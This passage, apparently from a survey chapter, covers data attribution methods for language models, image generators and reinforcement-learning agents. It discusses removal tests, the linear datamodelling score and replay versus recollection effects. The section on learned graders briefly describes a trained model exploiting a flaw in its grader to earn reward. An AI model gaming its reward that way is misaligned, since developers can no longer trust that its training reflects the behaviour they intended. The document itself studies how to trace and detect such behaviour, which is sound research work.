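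Some of the misses look like faults of the method. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of K-FAC's top sentences had no verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the rescaling of gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. Other misses may be real causes, since a model might well learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". Deleting such sentences and retraining the model can show whether they affect its behaviour, which counting hits can't do.

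### Removing the top-ranked examples

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, carried out this deletion for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five 67-million-parameter language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. They used some pairs as the query for an EK-FAC influence score and held back the rest for the final test, so that a good result could not come merely from matching the query. They then set aside every sentence that their rules recognised as a direct example of the phenomenon and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the data). Finally, they retrained each model from the same starting weights with the data in the same order.

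A change in accuracy after such a deletion means little by itself. When the researchers deleted 60,000 random sentences instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points on one phenomenon and fell by almost 5 on another. A removal test therefore needs controls:

- Random removal. Delete equally many examples at random, matched for obvious properties such as length.
- A cheap ranking. If deleting the top results of a keyword search does as much damage, the influence score has added nothing.
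- Gradient size. Delete the examples with the largest gradients, ignoring the query. These examples push the parameters hardest, so losing them may disturb many behaviours at once. A score that beats random removal may have found only these.
- Another query's list. Delete the top examples for an unrelated behaviour. The behaviour under study should hardly change.

Here are the average accuracies, in per cent, for five of the 15 phenomena:

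| Pair to tell apart | All data | Random removal | Keyword removal | Influence removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this mouse", "this mice" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| "the woman cleans", "the women cleans" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| "only Bill would ever", "even Bill would ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "should I ever join?", "I should ever join" | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| "herself who Karen criticized", "herself who criticized Karen" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

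Influence removal reduced performance more than random removal for every phenomenon in all five models, by 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues did not run the gradient-size control, but they divided each score by a measure of the gradient's size. They also tested the lists on one another's phenomena. Performance on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own list was deleted, and by 0.3 when another phenomenon's list was deleted. If the lists had consisted of sentences that matter for everything, deleting them would have hurt performance on the other phenomena too.

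Sentences that don't contain a pattern can still be part of the reason a model learned it, so the misses in the hit rates above are not necessarily errors. In the grammar study, direct examples made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon.

The last two rows of the table call for caution. A model that has not learned a rule should get about half the pairs right by guessing, so accuracies of 4% and 6% mean the retrained models consistently prefer the ungrammatical sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for phenomena the models had barely learned, the deletion may only shift preferences tied to the templates used to make the test sentences.

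The validation used by far the most compute in the study. Training 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs, whereas computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. For a model with billions of parameters, a developer can usually run this test only on a smaller version of the model or on a short stage of training, such as fine-tuning. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) also built a counterfactual check into its attribution method for image generators, and applied it to models trained on the CIFAR-10 and MS COCO datasets.

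### The linear datamodelling score

Removing the top of a list tests only the top of the list. The linear datamodelling score tests all the scores together:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_m, each containing, say, half the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query, q(Sⱼ).
3. Predict the query for each subset by adding up the scores τᵢ of the examples in it. A positive score must mean that the example raises the query.
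4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values:

LDS = ρ( [Σ over i ∈ S₁ of τᵢ, …, Σ over i ∈ S_m of τᵢ], [q(S₁), …, q(S_m)] )

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With several queries, researchers average each query's score.

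The three-row regression from the section on individual examples has three subsets of two rows. The query is the prediction at (2, 2). The table compares the influence function's estimates (0.056, 0.222 and 0.5) with the rows' shares of the prediction (1/3, 4/3 and 1):

| Rows kept | Prediction after retraining | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 1.67 |
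| 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.60 | 0.72 | 2.33 |

The influence estimates put the subsets in the right order, so their LDS is 1.0. The shares put the first two the wrong way round, so their LDS is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. (The 2 is the sum of the squared differences in rank.)

Estimates can get a perfect score and still be inaccurate, because the LDS depends only on order, not size. The estimate for row 2, for example, is a third of its true removal effect. Anyone who needs to know how far a behaviour would change, and not just which examples change it most, has to compare the sizes of the estimated and true effects.

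The result also depends on how much data the subsets keep. If we keep only one row at a time, the retrained predictions are 1, 1.6 and 1. The influence estimates then have an LDS of 0, and the shares have an LDS of 0.87. An influence function describes small changes around the full dataset, so it does well when one row is missing and badly when two are. A reported LDS is hard to interpret without the subset size, and the subsets should differ from the full dataset by about as much as the change the investigator has in mind.

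Random subsets are also a poor test of redundant groups. If the data contains ten copies of a photograph, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws. A method can therefore get a high LDS while badly underestimating the copies' combined effect. The LDS covers more of the ranking than a removal test, but it can't replace one when the claim is about a particular group.

### How many training runs a claim needs

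Unlike the regression, a neural network ends up with different weights each time we train it, because its starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. In 2023, Nguyen, Seo and Oh found that this randomness often affected a prediction more than a single training example did. They also found that examples with a consistent effect were rare, and argued that researchers should limit attribution to those cases.

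A short calculation shows how bad the problem can be. Suppose that the query has a standard deviation of σ between runs that differ only in the seed, and that removing an example shifts its average by d. If we train n models with the example and n without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, we need roughly

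n ≈ 16 · (σ/d)²

Detecting an effect as large as the noise between training runs takes 16 runs with the example and 16 without it. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 1,600 of each. This is why convincing removal tests nearly always involve deleting a group of examples instead of just one.

Pairing the runs can help a lot, because much of the noise may cancel if each model trained without the examples uses the same starting weights and data order as a model trained with them. The number of pairs needed is then about 8 · (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In the grammar study, the smallest average extra loss for any phenomenon was 3.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so five pairs were ample.

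Five pairs is also close to the minimum. If an effect is zero and positive and negative differences are equally likely, five pairs will all favour the claim with probability 1/32, or about 3%. With four pairs the probability is 1/16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Someone who tests 15 claims separately and divides the threshold by 15 needs nine pairs for each. Dai and colleagues avoided needing more pairs by averaging over the 15 phenomena and running one test. However, their five models share one data order and differ only in their starting weights, so the spread between them leaves out the noise from data order.

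Comparing averages over training runs can miss an effect. Suppose every run gives the desert cow a 50% chance of being a camel, and that after we delete some photographs, half the runs give 0% and half give 100%. The average is still 50%, even though the deletion changed the result of every run. In their work on distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore score examples by their effect on the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They report finding examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. An investigator should plot the results of individual runs as well as comparing averages.

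Noise also limits the LDS. If the seed causes as much variation in the result for the query as the choice of subset does, even perfect attribution scores would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the results. Averaging five models for each subset raises this limit to about 0.91. So an LDS of 0.6 may reflect a poor attribution method or too few training runs per subset.

### Errors within a single run

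Methods that follow the path of training, such as MAGIC, are meant to explain a single run, so researchers can test them without the noise between seeds. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave an example out of one training step, repeat every later step exactly as before, and measure the change in the loss on a test example. This measures less than the removal effect, since the example may appear in other steps, but it isolates the estimate's own errors.

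They trace these errors to three sources. The formula may describe the wrong training procedure, it may rely on approximations, and the hardware may not reproduce a calculation exactly. The last source turned out to be small. The most important error in the first group was assuming plain gradient descent when the model had trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, with and without a correction for this:

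| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

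Using the right formula helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. These formulas assume that each later training step responds linearly to a small change. The error at each step grows with the size of the step, and the errors accumulate until training ends. Scores are therefore least reliable for examples that the model saw early in a long run with a high learning rate. Developers choose the learning rate to get a good model, so they can seldom lower it to improve attribution. Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so an investigator could use it to identify which scores to distrust.

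People who supply the data may also try to influence their scores. In some projects, several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only the model updates to a central server, which may score each participant's contribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant can raise its score substantially, without reducing the shared model's accuracy, by adding a few synthetic examples tailored to what the scoring method rewards. If payments depend on the scores, honest participants may be underpaid.

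### When no single source is responsible

Sometimes a removal test finds that no example matters. Dai and Gifford argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026) that this is the normal outcome for image generators trained on enough data. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. For a given picture, they kept the starting noise the same and asked how the picture would change without each unit of training data in turn. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They call the largest of these changes the picture's counterfactual radius, which is small when no single unit made much difference.

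Retraining a model for every missing unit would have been far too slow, so the researchers used a design from their 2024 preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. They train several diffusion models separately and average their predictions at each step. Each unit is used to train a different combination of these component models. With 20 components, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, enough to give each of 162,770 images a different ten. To remove an image, the researchers switch off the components that were trained on it. Every other image has a different combination, so at least one of the remaining components was trained on it. This removes the image's influence completely, without retraining.

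They trained 24 of these ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius was smaller for ensembles trained on more images, a pattern they call attribution decay. A power law fits this trend well when they measure differences between images pixel by pixel (R² = 0.85) and less well when they measure differences in meaning (R² = 0.59). The decay also appeared for people and artists.

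Removing a single image might have less effect in a larger dataset simply because the image is a smaller share of it. To test this, the researchers split every dataset into 96 units, so that each removal took out the same proportion, and the radius still shrank. They also checked the ensembles against ordinary retraining, using 1,282 separate models of handwritten digits, and found the same decay. But this check covered only datasets of 256 and 1,024 images, so the results for larger datasets come only from the ensembles.

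The decay also undermines attributing a picture to the training examples it most resembles. One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose nearest match in the data was a landscape by Thomas Jones, an 18th-century painter. When the researchers removed all of Jones's works, the ensemble produced nearly the same picture. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the works of the nearest match's painter changed the picture considerably.

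Dai and Gifford conclude that finding a responsible unit is practically impossible for today's image generators. Their evidence makes this plausible for typical pictures when the unit is a single image, person or artist. But the conclusion is an extrapolation, because commercial models train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble did. "Unattributable" also usually means that removing any one unit changes the picture only slightly. In a test with black-and-white digits, where exact equality is possible, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed identical whichever unit was removed.

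The study doesn't show that training data as a whole, or large groups within it, have no traceable effect, as the researchers acknowledge. They suspect that the decay happens because the features that matter are repeated throughout the data. Each picture would then have many sufficient causes. Philosophers have long recognised that such cases are a problem for any account that defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. The duplicated row in the regression is a small example, since removing it had little effect until both copies were gone. An investigator who gets zeros for single examples should then test groups.

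Memorisation is another exception. Earlier work found that even commercial-scale generators produce near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million, and we can learn little about such rare pictures from a trend in averages.

MIT's account of the work, *When AI art has no author* (2026), says the question is open for text. Dai and Gifford expect other kinds of model to show the same decay, because the repetition is in the data. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, described in the first section, fits this view. A memorised passage often survived the removal of its exact copies but rarely survived when partial matches were removed too, so the cause could be found once the group of removed examples was large enough.

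The choice of unit matters most in legal disputes. Dai and Gifford suggest that their result could help a company to argue that a picture doesn't derive from any particular copyrighted work, and that companies could keep generating pictures until one has a small enough radius. But a small radius doesn't prove that a picture isn't a copy. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai accepts that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still produce something like it if traces of the painting remained in the data. Parodies and photographs in which it appears would be such traces. If a dataset contains the painting and many such derivatives, removing any one of them may not change the model's output. To test whether the painting was the source, an investigator would have to remove the original and everything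 derived from it as one unit.

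## Why attribution is harder when an agent generates its own training data

The retraining tests in the previous section remove some examples and leave the rest of the data unchanged. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, removing an experience would also have changed the data that came after it, because what the agent learns from one experience affects which experiences it has next.

Training usually runs in rounds. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm. The agent acts until it has filled a buffer with records, an update changes its policy, and the agent uses the new policy to fill the next buffer. Each experience therefore contributes to an update, as any training example does, and also affects what the updated agent does and sees.

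Suppose a delivery robot bumps into a closed door and learns to avoid the corridor behind it. It then collects no more data there, so it never learns that the door is usually open. If we delete the record of the bump and retrain the robot on its other records, the corridor is still missing from the data. Hu and colleagues warn that errors in attribution scores that ignore an example's effect on later data collection may compound exponentially over successive rounds.

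### Two ways to drop an experience

Rege defines an effect for each way of treating the later data. In both definitions, dropping an experience means giving it zero weight in training. The agent still takes the action and receives the reward but doesn't learn from them, so everything up to that moment stays the same.

The replay effect keeps all later experience as recorded:

replay effect = q(agent trained on the record without the experience) − q(agent as trained)

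For the recollection effect, the changed agent gathers its later experience anew. Its actions and the environment's responses are partly random, so the definition compares averages:

recollection effect = E[q | experience dropped, later data new] − E[q | experience kept, later data new]

Here q is the query and E is the average over everything that could happen after the experience. (Rege's own name for this effect is "conditional intervention".)

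### A bandit with two rounds

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, and it is about the simplest environment in which the two effects differ. The agent's policy is a single number p, the probability that it pulls arm 1. Rege's update rule works on the log-odds of arm 1, log(p / (1 − p)):

- after a pull of arm 1, add η · w · reward / p
- after a pull of arm 0, subtract η · w · reward / (1 − p)

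where η is the step size and w is the weight of the experience, normally 1. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives rare choices a larger effect, which compensates for how seldom they occur.

In this example, the step size is 1, both arms always give a reward of 1, and p, the probability of pulling arm 1, starts at 0.5. In round 1 the agent pulls arm 1. The log-odds rise from 0 to 2, so p rises to 0.881. In round 2 the agent pulls arm 0, which had a probability of 0.119. The log-odds fall by 1/0.119, or about 8.4, so p falls to 0.002.

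We find the replay effect of round 1 by dropping that round and keeping the recorded pull of arm 0. The agent then enters round 2 at p = 0.5, the log-odds fall by only 2, and p ends at 0.119, which is 0.117 higher than with round 1 included. The reward for pulling arm 1 therefore seems to have made the agent less likely to pull it. The calculation is correct, because round 1 made the later pull of arm 0 more surprising and so increased its effect. But without round 1, the agent might well have pulled a different arm in round 2.

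The recollection effect takes this into account:

| Arm pulled in round 2 | Probability, round 1 kept | Final p | Probability, round 1 dropped | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| Arm 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| Average | | 0.844 | | 0.5 |

The average falls from 0.844 to 0.5, a recollection effect of −0.344. Round 1 made the agent favour arm 1, as one would expect.

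Part of this fall would occur even if the agent's choices in round 2 kept their original probabilities. This part is the expected replay effect, the average over both possible records:

0.881 × (0.881 − 0.958) + 0.119 × (0.119 − 0.002) = −0.054

The rest comes from the change in the data. Dropping round 1 lowers the probability of a second pull of arm 1 by 0.381, and for the changed agent the two possible pulls lead to final values that are 0.762 apart:

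(0.5 − 0.881) × (0.881 − 0.119) = −0.290

Changed data, which replay leaves out, account for 84% of the recollection effect. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If we average the replay effects using the changed agent's probabilities, expected replay becomes +0.020 and changed data −0.364. Rege proves the decomposition for a tiny change in weight, where the order makes no difference.

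In the original split, expected replay has the same sign as the recollection effect, but Rege proves that the signs can also differ. In the example, p starts at 0.25 and both arms again always give a reward. The step size is 0.275 in round 1, so that a pull of arm 1 raises p to exactly 0.5, and 2 in round 2. A small increase in the weight of round 1 then lowers the final p on either possible record, at a rate of 0.019 per unit of weight. If the agent chooses anew in round 2, the same increase raises the final p at a rate of 0.245.

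### What the records leave out

Rege proves that, in general, replays do not determine the recollection effect, however thorough they are. This holds even if an investigator knows every possible sequence of later events, how likely each one was for the original agent, and how the final agent would turn out on each of them for any weight of the experience, which is the most any replay could provide.

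The proof constructs environments that look identical in replay but respond differently to a changed agent. After round 1, the agent's state is a single number, which is 0 if it learned normally and −1 if we drop the experience. In round 2, the environment returns 0 or 1, and the number the agent receives becomes its final state. Environment A returns 1 with log-odds of 2 × state, and environment B returns 1 with log-odds of −2 × state.

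The original agent has state 0, so both environments return 0 and 1 equally often. On any fixed record, the final state is the recorded number, so the replay effect is zero in both. But when we drop round 1 and let the agent continue, the probability of a 1 changes from 0.5 to 0.119 in A and to 0.881 in B, giving re-collection effects of −0.381 and +0.381. Records made by the original agent can't distinguish A from B because they don't show how each environment responds to an agent in another state.

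Rege also identifies conditions under which logged data suffice:

- The later data do not depend on the agent, as when a classifier trains on photographs collected in advance. The recollection effect then equals the expected replay effect.
- The agent affects later data only through its choice of actions. The investigator must also know the update rule and the policy's action probabilities, the original agent must have had some chance of doing anything the changed agent might do, and the query must be computable from the logs.

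Under the second set of conditions, the investigator can reweight recorded runs by how much more or less likely the changed agent would have been to produce them:

weight of a run = product over later steps of [ π_changed(action) / π_original(action) ]

In the bandit, runs that continue with arm 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.881 = 0.57, and runs that continue with arm 0 get 0.5/0.119 = 4.19. Reweighting the original agent's runs with these weights, with round 1 dropped from the updates, gives the correct average of 0.5. But this requires many runs that share the same history up to the experience, and a developer usually has only one. The weights also become unstable over long runs because they are products of the ratios for each action. If each of 100 later actions is 10% more likely under the changed agent, the run gets a weight of almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the average.

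Small training steps make replay approximately right. Rege shows for the bandit that the gap between the expected replay and recollection effects shrinks with the square of the step size if the policy stays away from probabilities of 0 and 1. In the first example, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.01 means changed data account for 1% of the recollection effect. But the bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so small steps alone don't guarantee accuracy over a long run.

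How much this matters in practice is not yet clear. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution estimates that account for changes in the data the agent generates with estimates that don't. The two were about equally accurate for two simulated walking robots. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, accounting for the changes raised the average correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.46 to 0.69, though the lower figure has a standard error of 0.16. The comparisons covered only two rounds of training, and Liu and colleagues leave open when the effect of changed data dominates.

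The theorem is about inference from records. An investigator who can restart both a saved copy of the agent and the environment from just before the experience can measure the recollection effect directly. But like the removal tests in the previous section, this takes many runs, because the effect of one experience among millions is usually tiny compared with random variation.

### Methods that measure different things

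The first section listed several choices that define an attribution. Rege uses three of them as axes for comparing methods for agents: the unit that receives credit, the treatment of later data, and the target, which is the quantity that the score explains. Even for round 1 of the bandit, the choices matter:

- With the recorded later data and the final probability of arm 1 as the target, the effect of dropping the round is +0.117.
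- With new later data and the same target, it is −0.344.
- If the target is the probability of arm 1 straight after round 1, later data don't matter and the effect is −0.381.
- If the target is the agent's average reward, the effect is zero, because both arms always pay.

Each of these numbers measures something different, and published methods differ in the same way. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, filters a language model's recent attempts at its training tasks by scoring them. Rege's comparison also includes work by Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) on agents that train repeatedly on stored experience, Tan and colleagues (2025) on the training questions of language models, and Gottesman and colleagues (2020) on estimating from old records how good a policy is.

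| Work | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rege | One experience at one point in a run | Collected anew | Final agent |
| Hu and colleagues | One record in the current buffer | Not considered beyond the current round | An action's probability, or an estimate of return, in that round |
| *Learning from the Right Rollouts* | One recent rollout | Short window | Behaviour soon afterwards |
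| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in one training step | Collected anew | Estimated return after several rounds |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | One stored experience | Kept as stored | Final performance |
| Tan and colleagues | One training question, however often it appears | Approximated by retracing the training path | Final training reward |
| Gottesman and colleagues | One step in a fixed set of records | Fixed | An estimate of a policy's value |

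The scores in the last row measure how much an evaluation depends on its data. No agent learns anything here, so using these scores to explain how an agent acquired a habit would be what Rege calls a category mistake.

For methods that look only a few rounds ahead, Rege defines an intermediate quantity in which the changed agent gathers new data for L rounds, and later data follow the probabilities they had under the original agent. Setting L to 0 gives the expected replay effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives the full recollection effect. The error from stopping early depends on how much of the parameter change survives into later rounds, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the final result varies with the data. A short window is therefore reasonable if the change fades quickly, but it would be a poor choice for the robot that permanently avoids the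 corridor.

Choosing the unit of attribution also takes more care than with a fixed dataset. In round 1 of the bandit, a rewarded pull of arm 1 adds 2 to the log-odds. The same pull in round 2, at p = 0.881, would add only 1.14. Giving both pulls the same score because they look identical would hide this difference.

Some algorithms grade experiences against one another, so the effect of leaving one out depends on whether it is removed before or after the grading. Developers often train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, points out that a group contributes nothing if all its rewards are equal. Suppose only one attempt in a group of four succeeds. If we delete the success before the comparison, the other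 three have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. If we delete it after the comparison, training still makes the model less likely to repeat what it did in the three failures.

### Rewards that arrive late

A chess program may receive its only reward at the end of a game, after dozens of moves. The training algorithm has to divide the credit among the moves before anyone can attribute the program's behaviour to its games. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm, credits each action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. This works on average, but Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, note that the resulting updates vary a great deal. If 100 rewards follow an action and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the credit for the action has a standard deviation of 10, so an action can easily get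 high credit by luck in a single rollout.

PPO reduces this noise with a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation. The agent learns from the advantage estimate, which is roughly how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Hu and colleagues found that the records that most harmed learning had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, many of these estimates had the wrong sign, so training encouraged poor moves and discouraged good ones.

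The critic also learned from the agent's earlier experience. A harmful record may therefore contain an ordinary event with a wrong advantage estimate, and the error may come from older records used to train the critic. If we replay training without an early experience, the critic changes too, so we must decide whether to keep the recorded advantage estimates or let the changed critic compute new ones.

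An experience can also take several rounds of training to show its effect. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found experiences that looked harmful within one round but improved the agent over a longer period. Single-round scores also tended to overestimate the long-term value of experiences from late in an episode.

How much an agent gains from a rollout also depends on the update rule. Li and colleagues computed Shapley values for 50 recorded rollouts of an agent trying to control a simple simulated system. Under REINFORCE, rollouts that carried more information about the system tended to have lower Shapley values, with a correlation of −0.38. After they rescaled the inputs to make the updates steadier, the correlation became +0.29. They attribute the negative correlation to noisy updates, which had helped the agent escape a poor region of parameters.

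The values are doubtful because four-fifths of the evaluations used the result of a single update instead of full training, and because removing the fifth of the attempts with the lowest values did far more damage than removing a random fifth. Even so, a score computed under one training algorithm clearly shouldn't be assumed to hold under another.

### Learned and changing graders

In many training runs, the reward comes from another model. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a hate-speech classifier as the grader. They measured the result with a different classifier in case the model had learned to exploit the first one's errors. If a model does exploit such an error, its rollouts only partly explain its behaviour. The investigator also has to work out why the grader gave those rollouts a high reward. This is a separate data attribution problem, with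 the grader's output as the query and the grader's training data as the examples.

Graders can also change during training. This alone doesn't prevent an investigator from using the reweighting method described above, because Rege's conditions allow rewards to depend on the recorded history or follow a fixed schedule. In Nautiyal's experiment, which used such a schedule, a language model received a bonus for writing a nonsense word, but only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps.

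The method fails when the grader depends on the agent in an unknown way. Suppose the developers regularly test the current agent, notice that it is exploiting a flaw in the grader, and fix the flaw without recording the tests. If the agent had missed the experience that taught it this exploit, the developers might never have fixed the grader, and all later rewards would have been different. Logs from the original run don't show what those rewards would have been. Rege's proof for this case uses the same construction as environments A and B, where the number returned in round 2 is now a reward.

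### Several stages of training

Developers often train a model on written examples before reinforcement learning begins, so a behaviour may have causes in both stages. Nautiyal first trained a model on ten examples that paired the prompt "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT", then rewarded the word during reinforcement learning. The model did not learn the behaviour without the first stage.

In an earlier version of the experiment, with the bonus in place throughout, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the share of test responses containing the word by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the random seed. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. With one seed, however, about 65% of responses still contained the word after the rewarded rollouts were removed, which Nautiyal attributes to the first stage. An investigator who scored only the rollouts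 would have missed that part of the cause.

The two stages can also interact. A bonus cannot reinforce the word if the model never writes it, so the written examples and the bonus may together produce a behaviour that neither would produce alone. As with interacting examples, separate scores for the stages would then not sum to their combined effect.

Attribution is harder still when one model writes the training data for the next, as in the experiments on subliminal learning described earlier. Suppose we want to know how a document in the teacher's training data affected the student. If we drop the document but keep the teacher's recorded outputs, the student trains on the same data as before. The replay effect is zero by definition, even if the document is the reason the student has the trait. To measure the recollection effect, we have to retrain the teacher without the document, generate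 a new set of outputs and train a new student on them.

An investigator could instead work backwards, first scoring the teacher's outputs for their effect on the student, then scoring the teacher's training documents for their effect on the most influential outputs. This can miss a cause that has a small effect on many outputs. If a group of documents raises the share of outputs with British spelling from 10% to 11%, about 1,000 of 100,000 outputs will differ as a result, but the investigator can't tell which ones from the outputs alone. The investigator would need to score the documents for their effect on the share of British spelling across the whole dataset.

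## Methods for attributing an agent's behaviour to its experience

An investigator studying which parts of its input a trained agent relies on can ignore the feedback loop between behaviour and training data, because the policy is fixed. Tracing a behaviour to particular experiences is harder, because an agent's behaviour during training can affect which experiences it has next. Existing methods make this manageable by considering only agents trained on fixed records, a few rounds of training, or agents small enough for their training to be replayed exactly.

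### What an agent's decision depends on

If a saliency map for a game-playing agent highlights an enemy ship, we might conclude that the agent is avoiding the ship. We can test this by moving only the ship and checking whether the agent acts differently. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps for agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then used counterfactual tests on Atari games to evaluate claims based on three types of map. They concluded that the maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it.

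Shapley values can also score the features an agent observes, but the investigator has to choose which output to explain. Suppose a robot sees a light that is red or blue equally often. It takes the left door on red and the right door on blue, and both doors lead to the goal. When the light is red, the robot goes left with probability 1. If we hide the light and average over its colours, that probability falls to 0.5, so the light's score for behaviour is 0.5. Its score for performance is zero, because the robot reaches the goal either way. If the wrong door were locked each time, the performance score would also be 0.5, even though the policy would be the same.

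*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by Beechey and colleagues, introduced scores for how much each feature contributes to an agent's performance, and compared them with scores for the policy's choices in small grid worlds. Each score requires estimates of the agent's expected return with different sets of features hidden, for example by running the agent many times. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that one earlier method limited how many features it hid at once to keep training stable, so its scores don't satisfy the Shapley conditions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation needed by training a model to output the scores directly, instead of calculating them separately for each input. This approach can explain the agent's behaviour, its outcomes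 and its predictions of future reward.

### Retraining without a group of trajectories

Some agents learn from a fixed set of recorded rollouts, often called trajectories. Since these agents collect no data of their own, an investigator can measure the effect of a group of trajectories by deleting it and retraining. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) used this to explain individual decisions. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, describes their procedure:

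1. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers with a neural network, and group similar trajectories into clusters.
2. Train one agent on all the data and, for each cluster, another agent on everything else.
3. Choose a state and compare the agents' actions there.
4. Attribute the original action to a cluster whose removal changes the action a lot but leaves the dataset as a whole similar to what it was.

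The study applied this procedure to a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated running robot. The procedure measures the effect of removing a cluster by retraining without it, so it doesn't depend on a gradient approximation. As with any retraining test, though, the investigator needs repeated runs to tell a cluster's effect from noise.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out that it can also be hard to tell what the trajectories in a cluster have in common. One reason is that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides recorded trajectories into segments that each show one behaviour and attributes actions to those segments.

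Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, extended the approach to agents with two competing objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. They ran a trained agent for 25 episodes, cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps and clustered them. Then they trained a smaller network to imitate the agent from all the segments, and another for each cluster left out. These are the results for the running robot when both objectives had equal weight:

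| Segments used | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All but cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| All but cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| All but cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the recordings, cluster 0 shows small, slow hops, and clusters 1 and 2 show longer and faster strides. This fits the results for clusters 0 and 2 but not for cluster 1, since removing its fast strides made the imitator faster.

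The imitators also differ from the agent they are meant to explain. For a swimming robot whose objective put most of the weight on saving energy, the imitator trained on all segments scored 36% higher on speed than the original agent, whereas removing any one cluster changed the speed score by at most 28%. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. A more basic limitation is that the recordings come from the finished agent, not from its training. The method can show which of the agent's current movements an imitator needs to balance speed and energy as the agent does, but not which experiences taught the agent to move that way.

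### Scoring experiences without retraining

Many agents store their past experiences and train on them repeatedly. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka et al., 2024) adapts turn-over dropout to estimate what one stored experience contributes. During training, each experience updates only a randomly chosen part of the network, and the software records which part. The investigator then compares the agent's performance using that part with its performance using the rest of the network, which never trained on the experience. This takes no retraining, but the investigator has to plan for it before training starts.

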